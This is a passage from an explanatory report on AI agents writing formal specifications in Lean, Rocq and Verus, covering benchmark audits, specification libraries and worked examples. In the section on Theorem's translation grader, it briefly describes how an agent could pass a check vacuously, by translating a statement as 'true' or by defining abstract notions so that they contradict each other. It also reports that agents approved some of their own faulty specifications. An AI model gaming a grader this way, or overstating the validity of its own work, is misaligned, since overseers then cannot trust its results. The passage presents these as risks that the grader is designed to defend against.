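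In the original tests of May 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had ten minutes for each of 161 problems. None solved more than one problem, proved more than three specifications equivalent, or proved more than 14 programs correct.

Sosso and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with three coding agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The agents could compile their Lean files, search Mathlib and revise their work. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour for each attempt, and Kimi, which ran on slower hardware, had four. An agent that considered an equivalence impossible to prove had to give an argument or a counterexample.

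In its first run, Claude wrote a compiling specification for every problem and proved 59 of these specifications equivalent to the reference. Only four attempts ran out of time. In 66 cases Claude argued that the reference was wrong, and in 22 that the two specifications were different but defensible readings of the description. In the remaining 10 it found a fault in its own specification.

Over three runs with different prompts, Claude wrote at least one arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems, or 98.8%. Claude judged validity itself, by comparing its specification with the reference and finding no error in its own. The researchers inspected its arguments but did not prove them. On their own, the two complete runs reached 91.3% and 97.5%. In the better one, Claude was given guidelines, usage examples and test cases.

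Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. One further problem relied on a faulty helper definition, which left 80 problems with a sound reference. Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference for 65 of those, or 81.3%. For another 13, its specification followed a different but defensible reading of the problem. When a problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, for example, the reference accepted them in any order, while Claude's specification required the original order. Claude wrote no valid specification for the remaining two problems.

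Asking for more interpretations hardly helped. For the 105 problems it had not matched in its second run, Claude wrote 290 more specifications, of which only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

### Mistakes in the specifications that people wrote

The reference specifications were written and reviewed with care, but half were still wrong. According to Thakur and colleagues, each took 25 minutes to write on average, and a colleague spent another 15 minutes reviewing it, which comes to about 107 hours for the whole set.

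Some of the faults affect only unusual inputs. One problem asks for a remainder after division by *p*, so the specification needs the condition *p* > 0. The reference joined this condition to the rest with "and" where it needed "implies":

- *Written*: *p* > 0, and the result is the right remainder.
- *Intended*: if *p* > 0, then the result is the right remainder.

A program can't make *p* positive, so no program meets the written version when *p* is 0. Sosso and colleagues found mistakes of this general kind in 15 references and misplaced or missing parentheses in 12. Another 21 describe the wrong behaviour. One selects the smallest prime where the task asks for the largest, and another describes decryption instead of encryption.

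A problem about palindromes shows how a careful specification can turn out weak. The program has to return true exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most *w*. The obvious specification is a single statement:

the result is true if and only if the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most *w*.

Thakur and colleagues avoided this version because a model could copy it into the program. They print a longer one as the better alternative:

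- If the result is true, the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most *w*.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false.
- If the sum is more than *w*, the result is false.

The last two clauses only restate the first two. A program that always returns false satisfies all four, because none of them requires the result to be true when both conditions hold. The single statement did require this. The writers weakened the specification by trying to make it look unlike a program.

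Claude's own mistakes were mostly omitted constraints; it seldom misused Lean's notation. After Claude received guidelines drawn from its first run, Sosso and colleagues counted 2 faulty specifications, down from 10.

These results weaken the idea that experts can reliably get a specification right just by reading it over, even for a function of a few lines. They don't show that models write better specifications than people, because the researchers who wrote the references weren't allowed to use executable definitions, and the agents could point out faults in the references while largely judging their own work.

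A proved equivalence can also be vacuous. If no program can meet either specification, both sides of the formula above are false for every *f*, so the equivalence holds whatever the specifications describe. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

### Proving individual examples

Yang and colleagues avoid both the doubtful reference and the difficult equivalence proof by testing specifications on examples. In their framework, COINS, a model receives the description and Python code of each of the 164 HumanEval problems and writes a Rocq predicate like the one for `sort_third`. Each problem has on average about 756 correct input-output pairs, which the specification should accept, and 10 incorrect pairs, which it should reject. The incorrect pairs come from versions of the program with deliberate bugs.

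A specification first has to compile. A model then tries to prove that the specification accepts each correct pair, with up to three attempts and access to Rocq's error messages. Finally, the model tries to prove that the specification accepts an incorrect pair, which would show that it is weak. The table shows how many specifications passed each stage when Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote all the proofs. The models date from the end of 2025 or earlier.

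| Writer of the specification | Compiles | First correct pair proved | All correct pairs proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 (28.05%) |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 (15.24%) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 (14.63%) |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 (4.27%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 (1.83%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 (1.22%) |
| Human experts | – | 124 | 50 (30.49%) |

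The last row shows how much a score depends on proving. Gemini failed on 114 of the experts' specifications, most of which are presumably right, so its own score of 28.05% doesn't mean that 72% of its specifications were wrong.

The 30.49% figure is not a strict upper limit either, because a model may write a specification that is easier to prove things about. Together, the six models passed on 59 problems, nine more than the experts. The models and experts both passed on only 29 problems, so passing seems to depend partly on whether a specification happens to suit the prover. Yang and colleagues also tried to prove the models' and experts' specifications equivalent on those 29 problems and succeeded for nine. For three more, they could prove only one direction of the equivalence, but a manual check showed that the specifications were equivalent.

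Much of the difference between the models comes from whether their Rocq compiles. Of Gemini's specifications that compiled, 36% passed every stage, a higher share than among the experts' specifications. This isn't evidence that Gemini's specifications are better than the experts', because problems for which a model can write valid Rocq are probably easier than average. Of 156 non-compiling specifications by the three strongest models, 70 confused types such as natural numbers and integers, and 34 lacked an import. An agent with access to the compiler could have fixed many of these errors.

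Some specifications compiled but were wrong. In one problem, the program must return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus tried to express "first" by requiring that every position of the returned string come no later than every position of a longest string. For the list ["a", "a"], the answer is "a", which occurs at positions 0 and 1. The specification then requires 1 ≤ 0, so it accepts no answer.

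Every specification that accepted all the correct pairs also passed this last stage, which used the incorrect pairs. Yang and colleagues infer that such specifications are usually precise enough. However, a weak specification fails this stage only if the model proves that it accepts a wrong answer, and the same model often failed to prove true statements about the experts' specifications. The stage also used only ten incorrect pairs per problem.

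### Running the specification on hidden tests

Agarwal and colleagues score specifications without depending on a model to write proofs. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An agent receives the problem statement, fixed data types, three sample tests, the Verus documentation and a worked example. It writes a precondition and a postcondition, and can run Verus on the samples any number of times within 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50.

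The scoring program then checks the specification against hidden tests. It first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given case. If that fails, it compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. The researchers had to extend Verus for this, because its specifications normally can't run.

There are four kinds of test, which the researchers explain with a simple task. A program searches a sorted list for a number *k* and returns its first position, counting from 0, or −1 if *k* isn't in the list.

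| Kind of test | Example | Specification that fails it | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Requires every entry to be larger than the one before | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| Reject invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | Doesn't require a sorted list | A correct program that relies on sorting can't pass |
| Accept right output | −1 for *k* = 24 in the first list | Allows only positions where *k* occurs | No program can pass when *k* is missing |
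| Reject wrong output | 3 for *k* = 20 in the first list | Allows any position where *k* occurs | A program that returns a later position passes |

The faults in the second and third rows tend to make a proof fail, but those in the first and last rows can let a wrong program pass unnoticed.

A benchmark for specifications needs good examples of wrong behaviour. The programming contest site Codeforces has many because its users can "hack" one another's solutions by submitting inputs meant to break programs that have passed the official tests. The site rejects some of these inputs as invalid, and others make real programs produce wrong outputs. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right verdict on all of them.

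The results are from 2026. The middle column counts specifications that accept everything they should, and the last column counts those that also reject everything they should.

| Model | Accepts all right cases | Also rejects all wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
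| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted all the right cases also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output, compared with about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes it doubtful that the clean result in the last stage of COINS reflects precise specifications, since more and better wrong examples might have exposed weak ones there too.

The agents repeatedly made three kinds of mistakes. They left out facts about the input that the problem statement guarantees and that a proof may need. They also wrote specifications that rejected correct answers. For example, Gemini wrote an overcomplicated condition about unions of intervals, while Opus 4.6 found a simpler one that was correct. Other specifications accepted wrong answers, such as pairs of numbers with a common divisor greater than 1 in a problem that asks for pairs without one. The three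 weakest models often failed earlier, because much of their output didn't compile.

For at least 86% of the problems, one or more of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test, so most of the failures weren't caused by limits on what Verus can express. Agents also often failed on a repeated attempt at a problem they had solved before.

These tests also give some reason to doubt the 98.8% figure from the CLEVER audit, which rests on the agents' judgement. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 that compiled but failed a hidden test. In the audit, by contrast, the agents could compare their specifications with a reference, and the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts. But Sosso and colleagues report that later attempts to prove programs against Claude's specifications exposed some defects that the comparison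 had missed, so the true share of valid specifications is probably somewhat below 98.8%.

### Specifications and programs on the same problems

The CLEVER audit comes closest to directly comparing specification writing with program writing, because the same agents did both for the same problems. The table includes only problems with sound references and counts one attempt per problem. The specifications come from the first run, in which the agents saw only the description. The last column excludes two problems because other parts of the benchmark make them impossible to solve.

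| Agent | Specifications proved equivalent, of 80 | Specifications considered valid, of 80 | Programs proved correct, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 58 (72.5%) | 70 (87.5%) | 70 (89.7%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 48 (60.0%) | 65 (81.3%) | 72 (92.3%) |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 33 (41.3%) | 52 (65.0%) | 53 (67.9%) |

All three agents did much worse at writing specifications than at writing programs when judged by proved equivalence. When judged by validity, Claude and Kimi each did similarly on the two tasks. With guidelines and examples, Claude's share of valid specifications rose to 95.0%, above its rate for programs.

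Neither comparison is fair. An agent writing a program could read the formal specification the program had to meet, while an agent writing a specification had to guess which interpretation of an informal text the reference used. But a program counted only if the agent also proved it correct, while a specification could count as valid without any proof. The audit therefore doesn't clearly show which task is easier.

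Claude took a median of 83 seconds and $0.25 to write a specification or a program, compared with 6.7 minutes and $1.17 for a proof. The people who wrote CLEVER's references needed 25 minutes for each.

Once the agents could choose their own specification, they usually completed the whole task, which was to write a valid specification, a program and a correctness proof. Over two runs, Claude did this for 151 of 157 problems (96.2%), excluding those that the benchmark's fixed parts make impossible. GPT-5.4 reached 90.4% and Kimi 75.2%. Claude also proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper definition. It succeeded more often when the fault made the specification weaker.

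In Verus-SpecBench, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex could solve the problems for which it had written a wrong specification. They counted only the 187 that have one right output for each input and for which they had results for ordinary programming. The model had solved 153 of these (81.8%) in Python.

That is good evidence that writing specifications is a separate skill, but it doesn't establish that specifications are generally harder to write than programs. The comparison included only problems where the specification had failed, so it could only favour the program. Establishing that would also require counting the problems where the program failed and the specification succeeded. The tasks also differ in other ways. Models are trained on far more Python than Verus, and a contest program may assume that its input is valid, while a specification has to state what valid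 input is.

Programming skill also doesn't seem to carry over automatically to writing specifications. In the study by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked last, although it had solved 66.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, about as many as GPT-5. The two models that did best in a mathematics competition, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5, also wrote the best specifications. This is only a hint, because the study covered just six models and their reasoning settings differed. DeepSeek and Claude 4.5 Opus ran without extended reasoning, while Gemini ran with a high reasoning setting.

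### Why the scores disagree

Claude Opus 4.6's scores vary widely from test to test. The CLEVER figures are from the second run, with guidelines and examples.

| Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, all 161 problems | The agent finds no fault in its specification | 97.5% |
| CLEVER, 80 sound references | Proved equivalence | 70.0% |
| Verus-SpecBench, 581 problems | Right verdict on every hidden test | 51.1% |
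| CLEVER, all 161 problems | Proved equivalence | 34.8% |

The three CLEVER figures describe the same run and differ only in how it was scored. Mistakes in the reference specifications account for most of the gap between 34.8% and 97.5%, and different readings of the description account for much of the rest. *VERINA* raises a more general objection to scoring against a reference specification, which is that one usually doesn't exist outside a benchmark.

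Access to tools also matters. The agents in the CLEVER audit could compile and revise their work, and in their first run all their specifications compiled. In COINS, 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's specifications and 33% of GPT-5's were rejected because they didn't compile. The languages and models also differ, so tools may not explain the whole difference.

Newer models do better, but it is hard to say by how much. Under CLEVER's original rules, which require both proofs, the best result rose from one problem in 2025 to 59 in 2026, but over the same period the agents also gained better tools and six times as long for each attempt. In a small test in the audit that held the tools constant, the older GPT-5.1 completed 31 of 80 proof attempts on 16 randomly chosen problems, and GPT-5.4 completed 52. Every model in the three benchmarks is older than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the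 Djinnlang programs, so the scores probably understate what the newest agents can do.

The models may also have seen the problems in training. HumanEval and its Python solutions have been public since 2021, and CLEVER's references since February 2025. Sosso and colleagues argue that memorised references can't explain their results. A model that had memorised them would have repeated their faults and proved the equivalence easily, but the agents rejected half of them. GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff predates CLEVER's release, also faulted seven of the nine bad references in the sample of 16 and none of the good ones. This supports the finding that the references are faulty, but familiarity with HumanEval could still have helped the agents understand the descriptions, and GPT-5.1 has probably seen HumanEval too.

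The problems in Verus-SpecBench are also harder. HumanEval consists of short exercises, while many Codeforces problems require a precise statement of what makes an answer the best possible. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on problems rated more difficult. Even so, each problem fits in a single file, with one precondition and one postcondition. The researchers expect specifications for real software with many files to expose further weaknesses.

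## Using specifications that already exist

An agent rarely has to write a whole specification from scratch. The predicate for `sort_third` took only 14 lines because Rocq's library already defines a permutation. Libraries, published standards and the programs that new software replaces contain many other notions that specifications need. Some of these sources are formal and ready to import, but others are prose that somebody has to turn into logic.

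### Mathematical libraries

Mathlib, the mathematics library for Lean, contained more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors in June 2026, according to Lean. Someone writing a specification mostly needs the library's definitions. In the factoring problem, for instance, one clause that helps single out an answer requires *p* to be the smallest divisor of *n* greater than 1. Mathlib has a function for that number, so the specifier can write *p* = `Nat.minFac n` and use the facts already proved about the function.

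Some software in daily use depends on Mathlib. SampCert generates the random noise that protects individuals' privacy in published statistics, and its developers used Mathlib's Fourier analysis to prove its sampling programs correct. Amazon Web Services runs SampCert in one of its products.

Coverage is very uneven, though. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, searched about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib and found 13 that concern numerical methods, all in two files. In Isabelle's main public archive, 12 of 1,040 entries concern numerical methods.

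The same researchers audited a competition for fast programs that factor a matrix *A* into two matrices *Q* and *R* on a graphics processor. The competition's accuracy requirement was short:

‖*R* − *Q*ᵀ*A*‖ ≤ 20*n*ε‖*A*‖, and ‖*Q*ᵀ*Q* − *I*‖ ≤ 100*n*ε,

where *n* is the size of the matrix, *I* the identity matrix and ε the relative precision of the arithmetic. The five highest-ranked programs had passed all the competition's tests, but each failed on some of 1,050 further test cases, from 3 for the best of them to 357 for the worst. Stating the requirement formally takes matrices and norms, which Mathlib has, and a model of rounded arithmetic, of which Mathlib has only an experimental version. Proving that a program meets it for every input also takes a theory of rounding errors. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building one in a separate Lean library, VSCL, largely from a standard textbook.

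### Computer-science libraries

CSLib is a younger library that is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) say they want to define the essential concepts of the field in Lean, including the algorithms that a typical graduate knows. They also want to build an intermediate language, Boole, in which ordinary loops and assignments can carry specifications written in Lean. Eventually, they want to translate Rust and C++ into Boole automatically.

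They illustrate the first goal with merge sort. Its specification requires that the result satisfy `IsSorted` and that `List.Perm` hold between the result and the input. Both predicates already exist, so the specifier doesn't have to define them.

Early work on CSLib was mostly about systems that change state. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) describes the library's labelled transition systems, which consist of states, labels and a relation that determines which labelled steps lead from one state to another. Two states are bisimilar if each can match every labelled step of the other, and the states they reach are again bisimilar. A specifier could use both definitions from the library to describe a network protocol as a small transition system and require the real program to be bisimilar to it. *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*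 (Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker, 2026) uses the same definitions to add a logic that can express properties such as "after a request, a reply is possible".

Someone who wants to specify an algorithm will find much less. *CSLibPremiseBench* (Ji, 2026), a test of search methods, uses 801 theorems from CSLib that refer to other parts of the library. Of these, 301 concern programming languages and only 13 concern algorithms. Few projects depend on CSLib yet. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, listed three in April 2026. In a larger project now under way, Signal and its partners plan to use Mathlib and CSLib to verify Signal's messaging protocol and its Rust code.

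Agents may fill the gaps quickly. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how agents turned a textbook into a Lean library. They defined the types, then the functions, and then stated the theorems, with a review after each round. A library built this way saves work for people writing later specifications only if somebody has compared its definitions with the book.

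### Models of languages and processors

A specification for a Lean function can refer directly to the function's result. For a program in C, Rust or machine code, the specifier first needs a formal model of the language or processor that defines what each instruction does.

The June slides from Lean give a small example. Their model of a small language represents a program's state as its memory, its variables and a log of the inputs it has read. One program reads an input into *b*, copies it to *a*, and then repeatedly doubles *a* and subtracts *b* from it. Its specification has three clauses: the memory is unchanged, the log contains exactly one input, and *a* ends up equal to that input. The model already defines the memory, log and variables, so the specifier only has to combine them.

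Models for practical use exist too. Aeneas translates the safe part of Rust into Lean functions, and Microsoft uses it to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Kraken is a Lean model of x64 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Its developers started it after a hackathon in December 2025 and intend it for sequential programs that use common registers and memory.

For C, the difficulty is choosing among models. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formalisations of C, memory and related matters. Such models can give the same ordinary code different meanings. For example, signed integer overflow is undefined in the C standard but wraps round in CompCert's model. A proof that relies on wrapping therefore doesn't carry over to a model that follows the standard, even for the same program and postcondition.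 Galois wants a single extensible model for each major language. It also wants verification tools and logics to share foundations, and considers CSLib a step towards that.

### Published standards

A standard for encryption or a network protocol has more authority than any team's own specification, because other companies' products already follow it. But most standards consist of prose, tables and pseudocode, so an agent has to translate them into a formal specification. A proof that the program meets that specification can't reveal a mistake in the translation.

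*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large collection of security software in SPARK. AI agents wrote and verified nearly all of it, while a human supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed the results. For hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange function X25519, the agents proved that the programs compute the intended function, because the mathematics was simple enough to model. For the network protocols and all the schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array.

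FrodoKEM, one of those quantum-resistant schemes, lets two parties agree on a secret key. Its encoder spreads a string of bits over the 64 entries of a matrix. The smallest version of the scheme encodes 128 bits, or two per entry, and the larger versions encode 192 and 256 bits, or three and four per entry. The agent's encoder always used two bits per entry. Every proof succeeded, and the official test cases for the smallest version passed. Only the test cases for the larger versions exposed the fault.

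Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But in his overview he lists FrodoKEM as proved only to be free of run-time errors, so the proved properties apparently didn't include which bits the encoder should produce. A stronger postcondition would have helped only if its writer had taken the number of bits from the standard. If the agent had written "two bits per entry" in the postcondition too, the proof would still have succeeded.

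A second fault concerned SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. The standard derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the middle two. Again, every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent program, seemed to work because it doesn't depend on that order, but the connection failed at the first encrypted packet. Two copies of the agent's program would probably have communicated without error, since both would have made the same swap.

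Besides the text of the standards, the team could reuse official test cases for FrodoKEM and an established program for SSH. These cover far fewer inputs than a proof does, but they don't depend on the agent's reading of the standard. The standards can also contain defects.

### An old program as the specification of its replacement

A team that translates a working program into another language can require the new program to behave like the old one, so nobody has to describe the behaviour. The lean-zip developers used the C library zlib this way, but only through its tests. The company Theorem required a proof of equivalence for everything it translated.

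Theorem's *lf-lean*, the company's own report of February 2026, describes the translation of 1,276 statements from the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. A tool called rocq-dove handles each of them in the same way:

1. It generates a theorem from the Rocq source, which requires any translation to be equivalent to that source.
2. An agent writes the translation in Lean.
3. A converter turns the compiled Lean code back into Rocq, so that both versions are in one system.
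4. The agent proves the theorem in Rocq.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions.

People therefore review one rule for generating specifications instead of 1,276 specifications.

That rule is harder to get right than it seems. Theorem points out that the usual test for whether two types of data are equivalent, isomorphism, is useless for logical statements. Two types are isomorphic if values can be converted from one to the other and back without loss. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so any two true statements are isomorphic. An agent could therefore translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and prove the two equivalent.

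Theorem's rule therefore also compares the parts. If a statement has the form *F*(*A*, *B*), its translation must have the form *F*′(*A*′, *B*′), where *A*′ corresponds to *A* and *B*′ to *B*. In addition, *F* and *F*′ must agree on all corresponding arguments, not only on these two:

for all *C*, *C*′, *D*, *D*′: if *C* ≅ *C*′ and *D* ≅ *D*′, then *F*(*C*, *D*) ≅ *F*′(*C*′, *D*′).

The grader also has to prevent an agent from exploiting notions that the source leaves abstract. If the source assumes that real numbers with certain properties exist, without defining them, an agent could define the real numbers as an empty set. That definition would contradict the assumptions, and the agent could then prove every equivalence from the contradiction.

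The agents translated and verified 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest.

Theorem estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years and claims a speed-up of 350 times. The speed-up is much less certain than the number of translations, because nobody did the work by hand for comparison and the estimate relies on productivity in older projects such as seL4. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building rocq-dove. Theorem acknowledges that the textbook is probably in the models' training data, although proofs that its translations are correct would be new.

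A replacement proved equivalent to the old program also has its faults. If a billing program has always rounded the wrong way, the specification requires its replacement to do the same. For a new feature, the old program may have no behaviour to compare with.

### The specification of an earlier version

When a program grows, part of its old specification may still apply. Farchi (2026) tried this in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* with a simulated online bank that ChatGPT programmed. In the first version, customers could make immediate transfers. The main property was conservation, which means that the sum of all balances is the same before and after every transfer. The proof is that a transfer of amount *f* subtracts *f* from one balance and adds *f* to another, so the changes cancel in the sum.

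The second version added scheduled and recurring transfers. The program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the property and the argument stayed the same, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer once it falls due. Farchi would have had to rewrite the property if it had described how the program works.

However, conservation constrains the new feature very little, because a bank that never carries out scheduled transfers also conserves money. Farchi specified scheduling separately in the notation Z, with contracts that ChatGPT drafted. When he reviewed them, he noticed that they didn't require the paying account to belong to the customer who orders the transfer. The proof couldn't reveal this omission because stealing from another customer's account doesn't change the total.

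The proof was on paper, and it has a gap that a proof assistant would have exposed. The specification doesn't require the two accounts to be different. If someone transfers 5 from an account to itself, the formula gives that account two new balances, one 5 lower and one 5 higher, and the cancellation no longer works. A program that first subtracts and then adds would still conserve the total, which may be why the checks in Farchi's simulation never failed.

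Farchi calls his study anecdotal. He wrote the specification and judged the results himself, and nobody proved that the Python code meets the specification. The study still gives a good example of a property that survives a change to the program, though he acknowledges that conservation laws may be unusually well suited to this.

### Finding a definition and checking it

The following procedure suits any formal library:

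1. Search for the notion, by name and by description.
2. Read its definition and the definitions it depends on, and not only its name or comment.
3. Prove two or three facts that should follow if the definition means what is wanted, including one about an extreme case such as zero or an empty list.
4. Import the library at a fixed version.
5. Write only what is new.

Searching by name finds many relevant items but misses some. In Ji's test, a program was given only a theorem and had to find the CSLib facts mentioned in the theorem's original proof. A simple method that compares words and symbols put about 53% of these facts among its first ten suggestions and 80% among its first fifty. More elaborate methods that also used the library's structure were hardly better. The test concerned facts for proofs, so it is only indirect evidence about finding definitions for specifications. An agent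 that misses an existing definition will probably write its own.

Choosing a definition by its name can also lead to the wrong one. Someone writing a compiler that needs a supply of unused variable names might choose Mathlib's `Infinite`, which guarantees only that an unused name exists. CSLib therefore has `HasFresh`, which includes a function that takes any finite set of names and returns one outside it. Henson and Montesi give the two as an example of why computer scientists sometimes need their own version of a mathematical definition.

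Fixing the version matters because an edit to a definition that a specification imports can change the specification's meaning without changing its text. CSLib's installation instructions use the branch "main", which changes with every update, but users can name a release instead. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a large shared library. Its system approves a definition only if it faithfully represents the source text, and then forbids changes to the approved version.

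### A subtraction that stops at zero

Even a definition that everyone thinks they know can be a trap. Suppose a bank stores balances as natural numbers and an agent writes this program and specification for withdrawals:

```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_correct (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount = balance - amount := rfl

example : withdraw 3 5 = 0 := rfl
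```

Lean accepts all of it. The theorem states the obvious specification, that the new balance is the old balance minus the amount withdrawn. But natural numbers can't be negative, and Lean requires subtraction on them to return a natural number for every input, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. A customer with a balance of 3 can therefore withdraw 5 and end at 0, as the last line shows.

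The third step of the procedure would have caught this. After a withdrawal, the new balance plus the amount should equal the old balance. For all balances and amounts, that would be:

withdraw(*balance*, *amount*) + *amount* = *balance*.

This can't be proved, because 0 + 5 is not 3. Lean accepts a proof only under the condition *amount* ≤ *balance*, which is missing from the specification.

There are several ways to write the postcondition, and they treat the withdrawal of 5 from 3 differently:

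| Postcondition | New balance | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *new* = *old* − *amount*, in natural numbers | 0 | The customer receives 5 and pays 3 |
| *new* = *old* − *amount*, in integers | −2 | The customer has an overdraft |
| *new* + *amount* = *old*, in natural numbers | None | No program can comply, so the attempted proof fails |
| If *amount* ≤ *old*, then *new* + *amount* = *old*; otherwise *new* = *old* | 3 | The balance stays the same |

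The third version is incomplete, but it is safer than the first because its fault makes a proof fail. The last version still needs a clause about the cash, since a machine that pays out 5 and leaves the balance at 3 would satisfy it.

The same convention affects Farchi's bank. He remarks that his proof would hold even if transfers could overdraw an account, because it uses only the cancellation of −*f* and +*f*. But the proof fails with Lean's natural numbers. If an account with 3 sends 5 to an account with 10, the balances become 0 and 15, and the total rises from 13 to 15. An attempt to prove conservation in Lean would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't reveal the same problem in cash withdrawals, which are supposed to lower the total.

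### How reuse exposes errors and spreads them

A definition that appears in many theorems has had its meaning tested many times. Suppose a library defined a list as sorted if its first two entries are in order. The proof that merge sort returns a sorted list would still succeed, because merge sort does more than this definition requires. But nobody could prove that binary search works on every sorted list, because [1, 2, 0] satisfies the faulty definition, and a binary search for 0 checks the 2 in the middle, continues to the left and never finds the 0.

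If the definition instead required every entry to be larger than the one before, the proof for merge sort would fail on [2, 2]. So theorems that prove a list is sorted tend to reveal definitions that are too strict, and theorems that assume a list is sorted tend to reveal definitions that are too weak. An agent that writes its own definition for a single sorting program has only the first kind of theorem to check it against.

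Theorems that connect two definitions are especially valuable. Montesi and colleagues proved that, in systems where each state has finitely many next states for each label, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of Hennessy-Milner logic. If either definition had a serious mistake, this equivalence would probably fail.

A shared definition also lets one team build on another's theorem without first proving that their notions agree. Teams working with C often can't do this, because there are dozens of models of the language.

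But a fault in a shared definition affects every specification that uses it. Later users are less likely to look for the fault, because they assume that earlier users already have. Even many theorems about a definition don't help if they all omit the case that matters to a new user. Mathlib's smallest-factor function, for example, returns 1 for the number 1, although 1 has no divisor greater than 1. This is harmless in theorems that exclude 1, but a factoring specification that uses the function and allows *n* = 1 would require a wrong answer.

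CSLib's first method for measuring running time could mislead more people, because it counts only the steps that the programmer has marked by hand. The theorem that merge sort of *n* entries takes at most *n* · ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps therefore applies only to marked comparisons, and leaves out the work of splitting and copying lists. If the programmer forgot to mark the comparisons, the recorded time would be 0 and the theorem would still be true. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that users can place the marks wrongly, and plan more detailed models.

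### Agents with and without a library

No published experiment seems to compare agents that have a specification library with agents that must define everything themselves. Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the closest test, in which only some agents could use VSCL. Both groups received the same fixed theorem statement and definitions, so the test concerns the reuse of proved results and doesn't show whether a library leads to better specifications.

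*LeanCat* (2025) also concerns proofs, in this case in category theory. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro solved 7.5% of the medium-difficulty problems without library search and 17.5% with it. The agent solved hard problems only when it could search.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, come closer because their agent had to write the formal statements. They gave it 227 statements from university textbooks to express in Lean, and switched its tools on and off. Search, mainly in Mathlib, raised the share of statements that two judging models accepted as faithful by about 7 to 8.5 percentage points. Feedback from the compiler raised it by about 22 to 31 points. But the agent could use what it remembered of Mathlib even without search, so the search result measures the benefit of looking things up rather than of having a library.

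With all its tools, the GPT-5.2 agent wrote valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Newer models did far better without any tools. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements from GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. A further review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected. The newest models may therefore no longer need much help with Mathlib for textbook mathematics. Search could matter more for CSLib, because they have probably seen far less of it.

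Theorem's translation offers indirect evidence from software. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, in one case on 61. When an agent had to translate a statement together with everything it depends on, success became about three times less likely with each additional dependency, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem then gave the agents verified translations of the earlier statements, so they only had to add the new part. This strongly suggests that verified building blocks help, although Theorem didn't run a controlled comparison, and the agents were translating definitions rather than choosing them.

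Agents that write their own definitions can also create work for others. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a largely automatic Lean project, found that the agent struggled most with definitions. It added many unnecessary ones, some of which went against earlier design decisions. The most confusing errors arose when the agent's definition of a notion was mathematically equivalent to the existing one but the two were not interchangeable in Lean.

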